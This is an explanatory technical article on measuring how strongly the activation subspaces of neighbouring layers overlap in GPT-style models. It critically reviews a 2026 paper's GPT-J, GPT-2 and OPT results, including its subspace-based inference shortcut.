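# Layer-to-layer subspace coherence in GPT-style language models

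## What is an activation subspace in a language model?

A GPT-style language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Inside the network, each token has a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, that the layers change one after another. At a given layer, most of the length of a text's vectors lies in a few directions, and those directions span the layer's activation subspace. Subspace coherence means a strong overlap between the activation subspaces of consecutive layers. Thomas (2026) measured it in GPT-J 6B, an open model from 2021, in *Gated Subspace Inference for Transformer Acceleration*, a paper on running language models faster.

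### One token through the network

When a GPT-style model reads "she sat down on the river bank", it looks up the last word in a table with one row for each entry in its vocabulary (50,257 entries for both GPT-2 and GPT-J). The row for "bank" becomes the token's starting vector, or embedding. The length of this vector is the model's width, d. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al.) reports d = 768 and 12 layers for the smallest GPT-2, and the model card *GPT-J 6B* (Wang and Komatsuzaki, 2021) lists d = 4096 and 28 layers for GPT-J. The embedding does not yet reflect the word "river" in the sentence. In GPT-J, "bank" starts from the same vector wherever it appears, because information about position enters only later, inside the attention computation.

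The vectors then pass through a series of layers, or blocks, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part computes, for every token, a weighted mix of information from that token and the ones before it, which is how "river" can affect the vector for "bank". The feed-forward part works on each token's vector separately. Each part produces an output with d entries, which the network adds to the token's existing vector. At any depth, the vector is therefore the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

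In symbols, with x(l) for a token's vector before block l:

x(l+1) = x(l) + f(x(l))

The term f(x(l)) is the block update. The notation hides two things. Every block has its own f, and the update for "bank" depends on the vectors of the earlier words as well as on its own. Written out in full for token number t, the equation reads

x_t(l+1) = x_t(l) + f_l(x_1(l), …, x_t(l))

Later tokens do not appear, since the model has to predict them.

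Models differ in how they assemble f. In GPT-2, a block adds the attention output to its input, then runs the feed-forward part on the sum and adds that output too. GPT-J runs both parts in parallel on the same normalised input and adds the two outputs at once. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), the report on a later open model, writes this design as x + Attn(LN(x)) + FF(LN(x)), where LN is layer normalisation, and says the parallel layout is mainly for efficiency. (Its own model has two separate normalisations because of a coding oversight, which made no difference in small-scale tests.) Both designs fit the equation above, though f is longer for GPT-2.

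Each block carries its input x forward unchanged and computes only the addition f(x), so its output is x + f(x). Any function can be written this way by taking f to be the difference between output and input, but here the equation describes how the network computes its output. It does not limit the size of f(x). A block could in principle add a vector ten times as long as its input, or one that cancels it, so the size of the updates in trained models has to be measured.

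After the last block, the model normalises the final vector and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry, to get 50,257 scores. The softmax function then exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials to give probabilities.

### Layer normalisation

The blocks do not work on the residual stream as it stands. Each first passes the vector through layer normalisation:

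LN(x) = ((x − μ) / σ) ⊙ γ + β

Here μ is the average of the vector's d entries, σ is their standard deviation, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The gain γ and the bias β are vectors learned in training, and each normalisation has its own pair. Many newer models use a variant, RMSNorm, that does not subtract μ. With either version, making a vector ten times longer barely changes the result, so a block responds to the direction of the stream and hardly at all to its length.

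GPT-2 normalises the input to each attention and feed-forward part, and normalises once more after the last block. Because the input normalisation happens inside f, the running sum itself stays unnormalised and can grow from block to block.

Dividing by σ is the only step here that is not a fixed linear map plus a constant, and GPT-2 can be retrained to work almost as well without it. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced σ with a fixed number in one normalisation after another, with some further training in between, until they had replaced it in all of them. The validation loss of GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, rose by about 0.03. This gives some support for analysing the stream with linear algebra and treating normalisation as a minor complication, though the retrained models are not identical to the originals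 and the result covers only the GPT-2 family.

### From vectors to a subspace

When a model processes a text of T tokens, each token has a vector of d numbers at each layer. Stacking one layer's vectors as rows gives the activation matrix X, with T rows and d columns. Thomas used a 512-token text, so for GPT-J the matrix is 512 by 4096.

The two natural places to collect the rows are before the block's layer normalisation and just after it. Thomas collects them after. The choice matters because a finding about one matrix may not hold for the other. In the raw stream, one token with a very large vector can outweigh all the others together. Normalisation gives every row the same length (the square root of d, so 64 in GPT-J). The gain then stretches some coordinates and shrinks others, and the bias shifts all rows by the same vector.

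Singular value decomposition finds the dominant directions of such a matrix. In words: look for the direction in d-dimensional space along which the rows, taken together, have the most squared length. Call it v₁, and call the square root of that total σ₁, the first singular value (no relation to the σ in layer normalisation). Then repeat the search among the directions perpendicular to v₁ to get v₂ and σ₂, and go on until no length is left. In symbols,

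X = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of V are the directions v₁, v₂ and so on, called the right singular vectors. Σ is a diagonal matrix of the singular values in descending order, and U records how much of each direction each token has.

The rank-k activation subspace is the span of the first k right singular vectors, that is, the set of all sums of multiples of v₁, …, v_k. No other k-dimensional subspace captures more of the rows' total squared length.

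An activation subspace can capture most of the total squared length of the token vectors and still miss one token entirely. Suppose X has two rows, (3, 3) and (1, −1), one for each token. The first direction is the diagonal (1, 1)/√2, with σ₁ = √18, and the second is the other diagonal, with σ₂ = √2. The rank-1 activation subspace is the line along the first direction, which captures 18 of the total squared length of 20, or 90 percent. The second token's vector is perpendicular to this line, so the subspace captures none of it. Thomas measures how much of a token the subspace misses with a residual ratio, the length of the part of the token's vector that lies outside the subspace divided by the length of the whole vector. Here the ratio is 0 for the first token and 1 for the second.

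An activation subspace depends on the text as well as the layer, since a different text gives a different X. The researcher chooses k; Thomas compares layers at k = 32 but uses subspaces of up to 256 dimensions to speed up the model. The number of rows, T, also limits the subspace's dimension, because 512 rows can span at most 512 of GPT-J's 4096 dimensions. Thomas doesn't subtract the average row from X before decomposing it, so if all the tokens share a large common component, v₁ will point roughly along it and use up one of the k dimensions.

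It makes sense to compare whole subspaces rather than individual singular vectors. When σ₃ and σ₄ are nearly equal, a slightly different text can swap v₃ and v₄ or rotate them within the plane they span, while the plane itself hardly moves. The subspace is still unstable at the cut-off if σ_k and σ_{k+1} are close, because which of the two directions it includes is then nearly arbitrary.

### Effective rank

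Since k is a choice, it helps to have a number that describes how many directions a matrix uses without anyone having to pick a threshold. The ordinary rank is no good for this, because it counts a direction with a singular value of 0.0001 as fully as one with a value of 1000. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, a signal-processing paper from 2007, proposed a softer count. Divide each singular value by the sum of them all, so that the results p₁, p₂, … add up to 1 like probabilities. Then take the exponential of their entropy:

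effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Four equal singular values give four shares of 0.25, an entropy of log 4 and an effective rank of 4. Singular values of 997, 1, 1 and 1 give an effective rank of about 1.02. The toy matrix above has shares of 0.75 and 0.25, so its effective rank is about 1.75. Effective rank lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and equals the ordinary rank only when all the non-zero singular values are equal. Multiplying the matrix by a non-zero constant does not change its effective rank.

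Thomas uses this definition, and all the values the paper lists for GPT-J layers are below 100. That is low for a space of 4096 dimensions, even allowing for the ceiling of 512.

Effective rank is not a recommended value for k, though. It is calculated from the singular values, while captured squared length depends on their squares, so many weak directions can raise the effective rank a lot while adding little squared length. For example, if one singular value is 100 and five hundred others are each 1, a rank-1 subspace captures about 95 percent of the squared length, but the effective rank is about 278.

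### Why directions at different layers are comparable

A direction at layer 12 of GPT-J and a direction at layer 13 are both lists of 4096 numbers, but that alone does not make the angle between them meaningful. In a network where each layer's output replaces its input, one could renumber the units of layer 13 and rearrange the weights on either side to match without changing the function the network computes. The angles between layer-12 and layer-13 directions would still change, so they would depend on an arbitrary numbering.

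The running sum removes the freedom to renumber coordinates separately at each layer. The network adds coordinate 7 of a block's update to coordinate 7 of the stream, so anyone who renumbers the coordinates after block 12 must also renumber them everywhere else, from the embedding to the readout. Every block therefore reads from and writes to the same d coordinates. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the entire stream, along with every matrix that touches it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Because the same rotation applies at every layer, the angles between subspaces at different layers also stay the same.

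Layer normalisation slightly complicates the comparison between layers. Elhage and colleagues fold the gain into the neighbouring weights, which keeps it out of the residual stream. Thomas measures activations after the normalisation, so each block's gain has stretched the rows. The coordinates still correspond, but two layers with identical streams and different gains would show somewhat different subspaces.

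Layers can share coordinates without using directions in the same way. If they did use them in the same way, the model's final readout should also work on intermediate vectors. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) tested this on eight models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 families. In the early layers, the final readout ranked the model's eventual prediction first at only about 1 percent of positions. With a linear correction trained for each layer, it did so at 20 to 35 percent. Much of the information was therefore already present in the early layers, in directions that the final readout does not use.

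All of this assumes that a model keeps a single running sum. *GHC* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) still describes that design as the backbone of modern language models, but some recent large models have moved away from it. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) widens the residual stream into several parallel streams and lets each layer mix them. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes Kimi K3, which has 93 layers and a width of 7168. Each attention or feed-forward part of Kimi K3 takes as input a weighted mix of at most nine sources, such as the embedding and summaries of earlier groups of layers. Researchers studying models like these must first decide which vector counts as "the" activation at a layer, a step that GPT-2 and GPT-J don't require because they keep a single running sum.

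Thomas measured the angles between the activation subspaces of neighbouring layers in GPT-J and found that they overlap strongly from the middle of the network onward. How much of that overlap would occur in any network whose layers add to a running sum, and what can we learn from the rest about how a model's representation of a text changes from the first block to the last?

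## How is the overlap between two layers measured?

The overlap between two layers is the average of the cosines of the principal angles between their activation subspaces. Two k-dimensional subspaces have k principal angles, which Camille Jordan introduced in 1875, just as two lines through the origin have one angle. The overlap is 1 when the two subspaces coincide and 0 when every direction in one is perpendicular to every direction in the other.

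### From activation matrices to angles

For a pair of layers such as 12 and 13, the calculation that Thomas uses goes like this:

1. Run a text through the model and collect the activation matrix at each of the two layers, X and Y, with one row per token.
2. Choose k. Thomas takes k = 32.
3. Decompose both matrices and keep the first k right singular vectors of each. Those of X become the columns of a matrix V, and those of Y the columns of W. For GPT-J, V and W are 4096 by 32.
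4. Multiply them to get M = VᵀW, a k-by-k table of dot products between the directions of one layer and those of the other.
5. Compute the singular values of M. They are the cosines of the principal angles.

Björck and Golub (1973), in *Numerical methods for computing angles between linear subspaces*, proved that step 5 gives the right angles. They define the angles one at a time. The largest possible dot product between a unit vector in the first subspace and a unit vector in the second is cos θ₁. Each later cosine, up to cos θ_k, is the largest dot product between unit vectors perpendicular to those already chosen. Every unit vector in the first subspace has the form Vy, and every unit vector in the second has the form Wz, where y and z have length 1. Their dot product is yᵀMz. The successive maxima of that expression are the singular values of M, so the singular values are the cosines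 of the angles.

The proof requires V and W each to have orthonormal columns, meaning columns that are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. Singular vectors always meet this condition, but bases from other methods may not, which is why Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, orthonormalise the subspaces they obtain by regression. Without that step, M would depend on the arbitrary lengths and skew of the regression coefficients as well as on the angles between the subspaces.

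### Two planes in three dimensions

One plane contains the first two coordinate axes, e₁ and e₂. The other contains e₁ and the vector (0, 0.5, 0.87), which is e₂ turned 60 degrees towards the third axis, e₃. The table of dot products M has 1 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the cosines of the principal angles are 1 and 0.5, and the angles are 0 and 60 degrees. The planes share the line along e₁, and one is rotated 60 degrees from the other around that line.

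A different basis for the first plane, such as its diagonals (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and (e₁ − e₂)/√2, changes every entry of M. The entries become 0.71, 0.35, 0.71 and −0.35, but the singular values are still 1 and 0.5. Likewise, if two layers use the same directions but rank them in a different order, the overlap is still 1.

### Four ways to summarise the angles

A comparison at k = 32 produces 32 cosines, and papers condense them differently. Thomas reports the mean and the minimum. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, report the mean squared cosine, as do Shai and colleagues. Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026), in *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, a study of 31 models, use the Grassmann distance:

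distance = √(θ₁² + θ₂² + … + θ_k²), with the angles in radians

The table gives all four for the two planes above and for two invented cases at k = 32.

| Summary | The two planes | 32 directions, each turned 14.4° | 31 directions unchanged, one turned 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Mean squared cosine | 0.625 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Minimum cosine | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Grassmann distance | 1.05 | 1.42 | 1.57 |

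With 32 directions, a mean cosine of 0.97 can mean that every direction has turned slightly, or that one has become orthogonal and the other 31 have not moved. The minimum cosine distinguishes these cases, but on its own, a minimum of 0 would look like a total change of subspace even when 31 directions are intact.

The mean squared cosine is the expected share of a vector's squared length that lies in one subspace when the vector points in a random direction within the other. Like the mean cosine, it doesn't show how spread out the angles are. It is also lower than the mean cosine unless every cosine is 0 or 1, so a reader has to know which of the two a paper reports. If all 32 cosines are 0.95, for example, the mean squared cosine is 0.90.

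The maximum Grassmann distance between two k-dimensional subspaces is √k · π/2, which is about 2.2 for k = 2 and 8.9 for k = 32. A distance of 1.05 could mean that one direction has turned by 60 degrees or that 32 directions have each turned by just under 11 degrees.

None of these summaries takes the strength of the directions into account. If v₁ holds 90 percent of the squared length in X and v₃₂ holds a hundredth of a percent, each still counts as one dimension out of 32. (Comparing the layers' covariance matrices instead would weight directions by strength.)

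High cosines can also make two subspaces seem closer to identical than they are. A cosine of 0.98 is an angle of 11 degrees, 0.95 is 18 degrees and 0.90 is 26 degrees. At 18 degrees, a unit vector in one subspace has a component of length 0.31 perpendicular to the other. These conversions hold for a single angle, but converting a mean cosine tends to overstate the mean angle. In the two-plane example, the mean cosine of 0.75 converts to 41 degrees, while the mean of the two angles, 0 and 60 degrees, is 30 degrees.

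Björck and Golub advise against using cosines for very small angles, because the cosine barely changes when the angle is near zero. To three decimals, it is 1.000 for any angle up to 1.8 degrees. They instead compute the sines, which are the singular values of W − VM, the part of W that lies outside the first subspace. Cosines are precise enough for overlaps around 0.95.

### The chance level

How high would the overlap be if the two subspaces had nothing to do with each other? Keep the first subspace fixed and choose the second at random. The squared entries of a random unit vector in d dimensions add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each has an expected value of 1/d. The same holds in any rotated coordinate system, including one whose first k axes span the fixed subspace. The expected squared length inside that subspace is therefore k/d. This applies to each of the k columns of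 W, and the average of their squared lengths inside the subspace equals the mean squared cosine. Hence

expected mean squared cosine = k/d

For k = 32 in GPT-J, the formula gives 32/4096, or about 0.008. Sharma and colleagues checked it by drawing random two-dimensional subspaces in three models with widths of about 4000, and found overlaps between 0.0005 and 0.0008, as predicted.

The mean cosine requires the whole distribution of the angles, which Aubrun (2021), in *Principal angles between random subspaces and polynomials in two free projections*, derived for the limit of large d. For two subspaces of equal dimension k, with k at most d/2, the cosines lie between 0 and

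2 √( (k/d)(1 − k/d) )

For randomly oriented subspaces with k = 32 and d = 4096, the largest cosine is about 0.18 and the mean is about 0.075, so an overlap of 0.95 is far above what chance would produce.

Random subspaces overlap much more when the model is narrow and k is large. Thomas also runs GPT-2, whose width is 768, with 256-dimensional subspaces. Two random subspaces of that size have a mean squared cosine of one third and a mean cosine of 0.51, and their best-aligned directions have a cosine of about 0.94. At k = 384, half the width of GPT-2, the principal angles in Aubrun's result are spread evenly between 0 and 90 degrees, so the mean cosine is 0.64. When k is more than half the width d, any two subspaces must share at least 2k − d dimensions.

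The planes in the example share a line for the same reason, since 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. Two random planes in three dimensions have an average mean cosine of exactly 0.75, so the overlap in the example is no higher than chance.

Researchers can also simulate the chance level. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, drew 1000 pairs of random 16-dimensional subspaces as a baseline for their study of how Llama-3.1-8B adds numbers, months and weekdays. They also point out that when two subspaces differ in dimension, a score of 1 may only mean that the larger contains the smaller.

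Two subspaces can overlap far more than chance predicts and still differ considerably. For each kind of request, Sharma and colleagues fitted a two-dimensional subspace to the activations that distinguish refusal from compliance. When they resampled the data and refitted the subspaces, the mean squared cosine between the old and new versions was 0.69 in Llama-3-8B, 0.40 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.33 in Mistral-7B. They call the subspaces highly reproducible because the chance level is about 0.0005. But a squared cosine of 0.33 corresponds to an angle of 55 degrees, which is large for two estimates of the same subspace.

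### Choices that change the result

The measured overlap depends on k, the number of directions compared from each layer. A small k restricts the comparison to the strongest directions. A larger k adds weaker directions and raises the overlap expected by chance, until at k = d the overlap is 1 for any two layers. Shai and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models on sequences that combined five independent random processes, to see whether the models would keep the processes in separate subspaces. Each process needs two dimensions, and the overlap between the subspaces fell markedly during training, but only in the first two principal components of each. A comparison that used only a larger k could have missed the separation.

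A single k does not suit all layers equally. Thomas reports that GPT-J's effective rank rises from about 15 at layer 3 to 83 at the last layer, so 32 dimensions exceed the effective rank in early layers and fall short of it in later ones. Jiang and colleagues set k at every layer to the smallest number of directions that captures 95 percent of the variance at the final layer. This adapts k to each model and task but makes Grassmann distances harder to compare across models and tasks.

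Small changes in the data can turn the top k directions substantially when the squared lengths on either side of the cut-off are close. Suppose k = 1 and the two strongest directions have squared lengths of 10 and 9.9. A slight change in the data that adds a cross term of 0.1 between them turns the leading direction by 32 degrees. If the squared lengths were 10 and 5, the same change would turn it by about 1 degree. At k = 32, if two layers have exactly the same directions but rank the 32nd and 33rd in opposite order, the mean is 0.97 and the minimum is 0, as shown in the last column of the table. A low minimum may therefore be due only to where the cut-off falls. Repeating the comparison at neighbouring values of k is an easy way to check.

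Thomas does not centre the activation matrices, so a large component common to all tokens will contribute one cosine close to 1 if it points the same way at both layers. At k = 32, a single cosine can raise the mean by at most 1/32, or about 0.03, so a common component cannot explain an overlap of 0.95 by itself, but at k = 1 it could account for the entire overlap.

Sharma and colleagues centre their data. They also remove two directions that track the model's decision to refuse or comply, because they argue that this shared signal inflates the overlap between different kinds of request. Averaged over the last 12 layers, the overlap fell from 0.83 to 0.67 in Llama-3-8B, but rose slightly in Gemma-2-9B (from 0.25 to 0.27) and Mistral-7B (from 0.30 to 0.33). Removing a shared component does not necessarily lower the overlap, because other directions take its place and may be just as similar.

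Overlap can be measured before or after layer normalisation, and the results can differ because the learned gain can increase or reduce overlap. For example, suppose one layer uses the direction (1, 1) and the other uses the perpendicular direction (1, −1). If both layers have a gain of 3 on the first coordinate and 1 on the second, the directions become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine rises from 0 to 0.8. If both layers instead use (1, 1) but only one applies that gain, the cosine drops from 1 to 0.89. Thomas measures after normalisation, while Shai and colleagues and Feucht and colleagues work with the stream before it, so Thomas's numbers are not directly comparable with theirs, even at the same k.

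A subspace fitted to a short text partly describes features peculiar to that text. The relevant sample size is the number of different rows, which may be well below T. Before GPT-J's first block, repeated tokens give identical rows, and Thomas reports that 128 directions capture the rows there with a mean residual ratio of 0.000. The 512-token text therefore probably contains no more than about 128 different tokens.

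Resampling the text, as Sharma and colleagues did with their prompts, would show how well the data determine each layer's subspace. But a layer's overlap with itself across texts would not be an upper limit on the overlap between layers. Two neighbouring layers may overlap more with each other than either does with itself on a new text, because their activation matrices are computed from the same tokens and the peculiarities of that text affect both.

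Jiang and colleagues combine the token vectors of each example into one vector before they compare layers. If a sentence has two tokens with vectors (1, 5) and (1, −5), both vectors lie mostly along the second coordinate, but their average is (1, 0), where that coordinate is zero. Subspaces of averaged vectors therefore describe how sentences differ from one another, and can miss the directions along which tokens within a sentence differ most.

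### Canonical correlation and CKA

Many papers on layer similarity use other measures, which can give the opposite answer. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the columns of X and a weighted sum of the columns of Y that correlate as strongly as possible across the tokens. It then finds more pairs in the same way, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The usual score is the mean of these correlations or of their squares, according to *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of such measures.

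Canonical correlations are also cosines of principal angles, as Björck and Golub explain, but between different subspaces. Each column of X has one entry per token, so CCA compares patterns across tokens, in a T-dimensional space (after centring). The overlap between activation subspaces instead compares directions in the d-dimensional residual stream.

CCA gives the same result after any invertible linear map of either layer. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) presents this as a main advantage, since it allows comparisons between separate networks whose neurons do not correspond. Within one residual stream, where the coordinates do correspond, CCA discards the difference in orientation between the two layers' subspaces, which is what we want to measure. If Y = XA for some invertible matrix A, every canonical correlation is 1, however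 far A turns the subspace.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) showed that no measure with this invariance can give a meaningful result when the vectors have more dimensions than there are data points. With 512 different rows and 4096 columns, for example, the columns would normally span the whole 512-dimensional token space at every layer, so any two layers would get the maximum score of 1. Some versions of CCA avoid this by first reducing each layer to its strongest directions.

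Kornblith and colleagues proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) gives the linear form, in which the columns of X and Y have mean zero and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

CKA compares the similarities between tokens at one layer with the similarities between the same tokens at the other. Rotating either layer doesn't change CKA, because the dot products between tokens stay the same. Rescaling a whole layer doesn't change it either, but some other invertible maps do. In tests by Kornblith and colleagues, CKA reliably matched corresponding layers of networks trained from different random initializations, while the overlap of activation subspaces is useless for this task.

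Two small examples show how much the measures can differ. In the first, each token has the vector (a, b, 0, 0) at one layer and (0, 0, a, b) at the next, with a and b varying from token to token. CKA is 1, as are the canonical correlations when CCA is applied to the non-zero coordinates, but the overlap at k = 2 is 0. In the second, four tokens lie on a single line, at positions 1, 1, −1 and −1 at one layer and at 1, −1, 1 and −1 at the next. The overlap at k = 1 is 1 because the line has not moved, but CKA and the canonical correlation are 0 because tokens that were together have separated. Shuffling the rows of Y at random would also leave the overlap unchanged. A high overlap means that two layers use the same directions, but individual tokens may still have moved a long way within them.

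## What was found in GPT-J, GPT-2 and OPT?

In GPT-J, the activation subspaces of the first two layers overlap little more than they would by chance, while neighbouring layers in the second half have overlaps of about 0.93 to 0.98. Thomas lists no overlaps for GPT-2 or OPT 6.7B, an open model Meta released in 2022, but applies the paper's other measurements to both. The input was one sequence of 512 tokens that mixed mathematical exposition, cooking instructions, financial reporting and a narrative about space exploration.

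### A shortcut through the subspace

The overlaps are a by-product of a method for running models faster. When a model writes text for a single user, the processor spends most of its time fetching weights from memory. A 4096-by-4096 weight matrix W has almost 17 million entries, and computing Wx for one token means reading them all. Thomas's method, gated subspace inference, tries to read fewer:

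1. Run a text through the model, collect the activations after layer normalisation, and keep the first k right singular vectors as the columns of V.
2. Compute M = WV once and store it. M has k columns where W has 4096.
3. Split each token's vector x into a part inside the subspace, Vg with g = Vᵀx, and a remainder r = x − Vg.
4. Since Wx = Mg + Wr, compute Mg for every token, and skip Wr if the residual ratio (the length of r divided by the length of x) is below a threshold ε. Otherwise do the full computation.

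Step 4 is the gate. When it skips Wr, the error is at most ε times the length of x times the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector.

With k = 256 and ε = 0.10, Thomas reports that 99.8 percent of GPT-J's tokens took the shortcut and that the model read 15.6 times less weight data. Its top prediction matched the original model's at 98.6 percent of positions, and 50 tokens of generated text were identical. Thomas calculated the speedup from the share of tokens that pass the gate rather than measuring running time. In *NoveltyGate*, Qi (2026) applied the same test to the feed-forward layers of a robot-control model and measured the running time. Deciding once per layer whether to take the shortcut gave a speedup of up to 1.61, but deciding separately for each matrix product gave at most 1.12, because moving data between the two paths took about as much time as the shortcut saved.

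The method needs a basis V at every layer, and computing each one from scratch takes time. Thomas compared the subspaces of neighbouring layers because, if they overlap, the computation for one layer can start from the basis of the layer before it.

### The overlaps in GPT-J

The table gives six of the overlaps that Thomas measured at k = 32. The last column shows how many directions would have to turn by 90 degrees to produce each mean if the others stayed fixed. The actual change may be spread over all 32.

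| Layers | Mean cosine | Equivalent number of directions lost, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.111 | 28.4 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.817 | 5.9 |
| 8 to 9 | 0.901 | 3.2 |
| 16 to 17 | 0.937 | 2.0 |
| 22 to 23 | 0.980 | 0.6 |
| 26 to 27 (the last) | 0.968 | 1.0 |

The mean cosine expected by chance is about 0.075, so the first value is only slightly above chance. If one direction were the same at both layers and the other 31 were unrelated, the mean would be about 0.10. A single component shared by all tokens could therefore account for most of the excess over chance. The first block replaces almost all of the strongest 32-dimensional subspace, and the next block leaves most of the new one in place.

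Thomas lists 12 of the 27 transitions between GPT-J's 28 layers. Thomas writes that the mean is above 0.95 from layer 15 onward, but the value between layers 16 and 17 is 0.937. The discrepancy is small, but the rise towards the later layers is less regular than the text suggests, and the 15 missing transitions could include other dips.

Over the same layers, the effective rank falls from 18.4 at layer 0 to about 15 at layer 3, then rises to 36.1 at layer 8, 64.1 at layer 16 and 83.0 at layer 27. (Thomas calls the rise monotonic, overlooking the early dip.) The strongest 32 directions could therefore stay nearly fixed in the later layers while the model adds many weaker ones that the comparison leaves out.

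Thomas also tested how well one layer's basis works for the next layer. The procedure builds a basis by going through the tokens and adding a direction whenever a token's residual ratio exceeds a threshold. Thomas reports that the procedure added directions 96.4 percent less often when each layer inherited the previous layer's basis than when it built each layer's basis independently. Only layer 0 needed a full decomposition, and later layers needed a few corrections at most.

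That is hard to reconcile with an overlap of 0.111 between layers 0 and 1. A basis built for layer 0 should miss most of the strongest directions at layer 1, and the procedure would have to add them. The 96.4 percent saving equals 27/28, the saving that would result if all 28 layers normally needed the same number of additions and, with inheritance, only layer 0 made any. A basis with a fixed maximum size could produce this saving because it would be full after layer 0, whether or not later layers used the same directions. The match may be a coincidence, but the inheritance figure is much weaker evidence of coherence than the cosines are.

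Thomas concludes that the blocks "have learned to preserve the principal directions of the activation manifold" and add contextual information as small changes to a slowly varying subspace. A manifold here is a smooth, possibly curved surface with few dimensions on which the activation vectors lie. In a companion paper, *Cascade Token Selection for Transformer Attention Acceleration*, Thomas (2026) makes the broader claim that the information carried by the activations lies on a low-dimensional manifold that rotates slowly through the model's layers. The cosines give evidence of how fast the subspace turns, but they cannot show that it carries the information, and one of Thomas's experiments gives reason to doubt that the strongest 32 directions carry it.

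### What the strongest directions leave out

As a control for the gate, Thomas discarded the remainder r for every token, so GPT-J ran on the k-dimensional part alone. The table shows the results in perplexity, the exponential of the model's average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 10 equally likely tokens. The baseline in the last column is each perplexity divided by its reported ratio to the original model's perplexity.

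| Directions kept | Perplexity | Reported ratio to the original model | Same top prediction | Implied baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 52,073 | 5,597 | 6.2% | 9.3 |
| 64 | 5,243 | 564 | 6.7% | 9.3 |
| 128 | 14.18 | 1.52 | 71.3% | 9.3 |
| 256 | 1.71 | 0.992 | 98.6% | 1.7 |

When only 32 directions of its activations are kept, GPT-J does slightly worse than a model that gives all 50,257 vocabulary entries the same probability. Thomas also compares layers at 32 directions, so the high overlaps describe far too little of the activations to run the model.

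The weak directions affect the model's output far more than their length suggests. At k = 128, the mean residual ratio is at most about 0.18 at the layers Thomas lists in detail, so the discarded part holds roughly 3 percent of a typical token's squared length. Discarding it raises perplexity by 52 percent and changes more than a quarter of the top predictions. Some of this damage must come from errors that build up over 28 layers, so the control does not show how much any single layer depends on its weak directions.

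GPT-J cannot have an original perplexity of both 9.3 and 1.7 on the same text, so the last row probably comes from a different text or a different run. If the baseline were 1.7 throughout, keeping 128 directions would raise perplexity about eightfold, and keeping 64 would raise it about 3,000-fold. The small subspaces fail with either baseline, but the apparent recovery between 128 and 256 directions could be partly due to an easier text.

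In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) found no such recovery in GPT-2. Projecting the residual stream onto its 256 strongest directions in blocks 3 to 8 raised perplexity from 47 to 145, even though these directions held about 99.9 percent of the variance. In Thomas's test of GPT-2 with k = 256 and ε = 0.10, every token passed the gate, so the model also ran on 256 directions alone, but its perplexity fell by 1.4 percent.

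Part of the difference may come from where the two projected the vectors, since Thomas did so after layer normalisation. The choice of text probably matters more. Salfati found the directions with 8,192 tokens and measured perplexity on other text. Thomas describes a single 512-token input for all the experiments, and apparently used it to fit the subspace and to test the model. With only 512 vectors to fit, 256 directions will leave little out. The near-perfect result shows that 256 directions are enough for those tokens, which is much easier to achieve than being enough for the model in general.

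Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, used held-out text to estimate how many dimensions six models need at their final layer. Even with the best compression Quemy tried, the models needed 70 to 90 percent of their width to stay within 5 percent of their original perplexity. In GPT-J, 256 directions are about 6 percent of the width. GPT-J was not one of the six models, but they came from three families and ranged from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, so it would be surprising if 6 percent were enough for GPT-J.

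Even with the gate, the results do not support the idea that a small subspace is sufficient. With k = 64 and ε = 0.05, GPT-J's perplexity stays within 0.1 percent of the original, but only 2 percent of tokens take the shortcut. With k = 128 and the same threshold, 21 percent do. The output is preserved at these settings mainly because most tokens still get the full computation.

Qi saw the same dependence in the robot model. The robot failed all ten test episodes when the model used a low-rank shortcut for every token. It succeeded in all ten when the model fully computed the 30 percent of tokens furthest outside the subspace at each layer. These shortcuts had rank 256 and minimised the error in each product's output, which made them better suited to the task than a plain projection onto the strongest activation directions.

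### GPT-2 and OPT

For GPT-2 and OPT, Thomas reports effective ranks, residual ratios and output quality. These do not measure whether neighbouring layers use the same directions, because two perpendicular subspaces can have the same effective rank and fit their own layers equally well.

The figures reported for GPT-2 may actually be GPT-J's. Thomas lists an effective rank for layer 20 of GPT-2, but the model has only 12 layers. The effective rank for layer 0 is 18.4, the same as GPT-J's. At the final layer, both models have a reported mean residual ratio of 0.173 at k = 128 and 0.061 at k = 256, with 37 percent of tokens below a ratio of 0.05. Two models with such different widths and depths could match on one of these numbers by chance, but a match on all of them looks more like a copying error. Thomas uses the similar effective ranks to suggest that larger models need no more directions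 than small ones, but that argument fails if the GPT-2 values were copied from GPT-J.

OPT is clearly different. At layer 0, its effective rank is about 350, and even 256 directions leave a mean residual ratio of 0.145. By layer 5, the ratio has fallen to 0.010.

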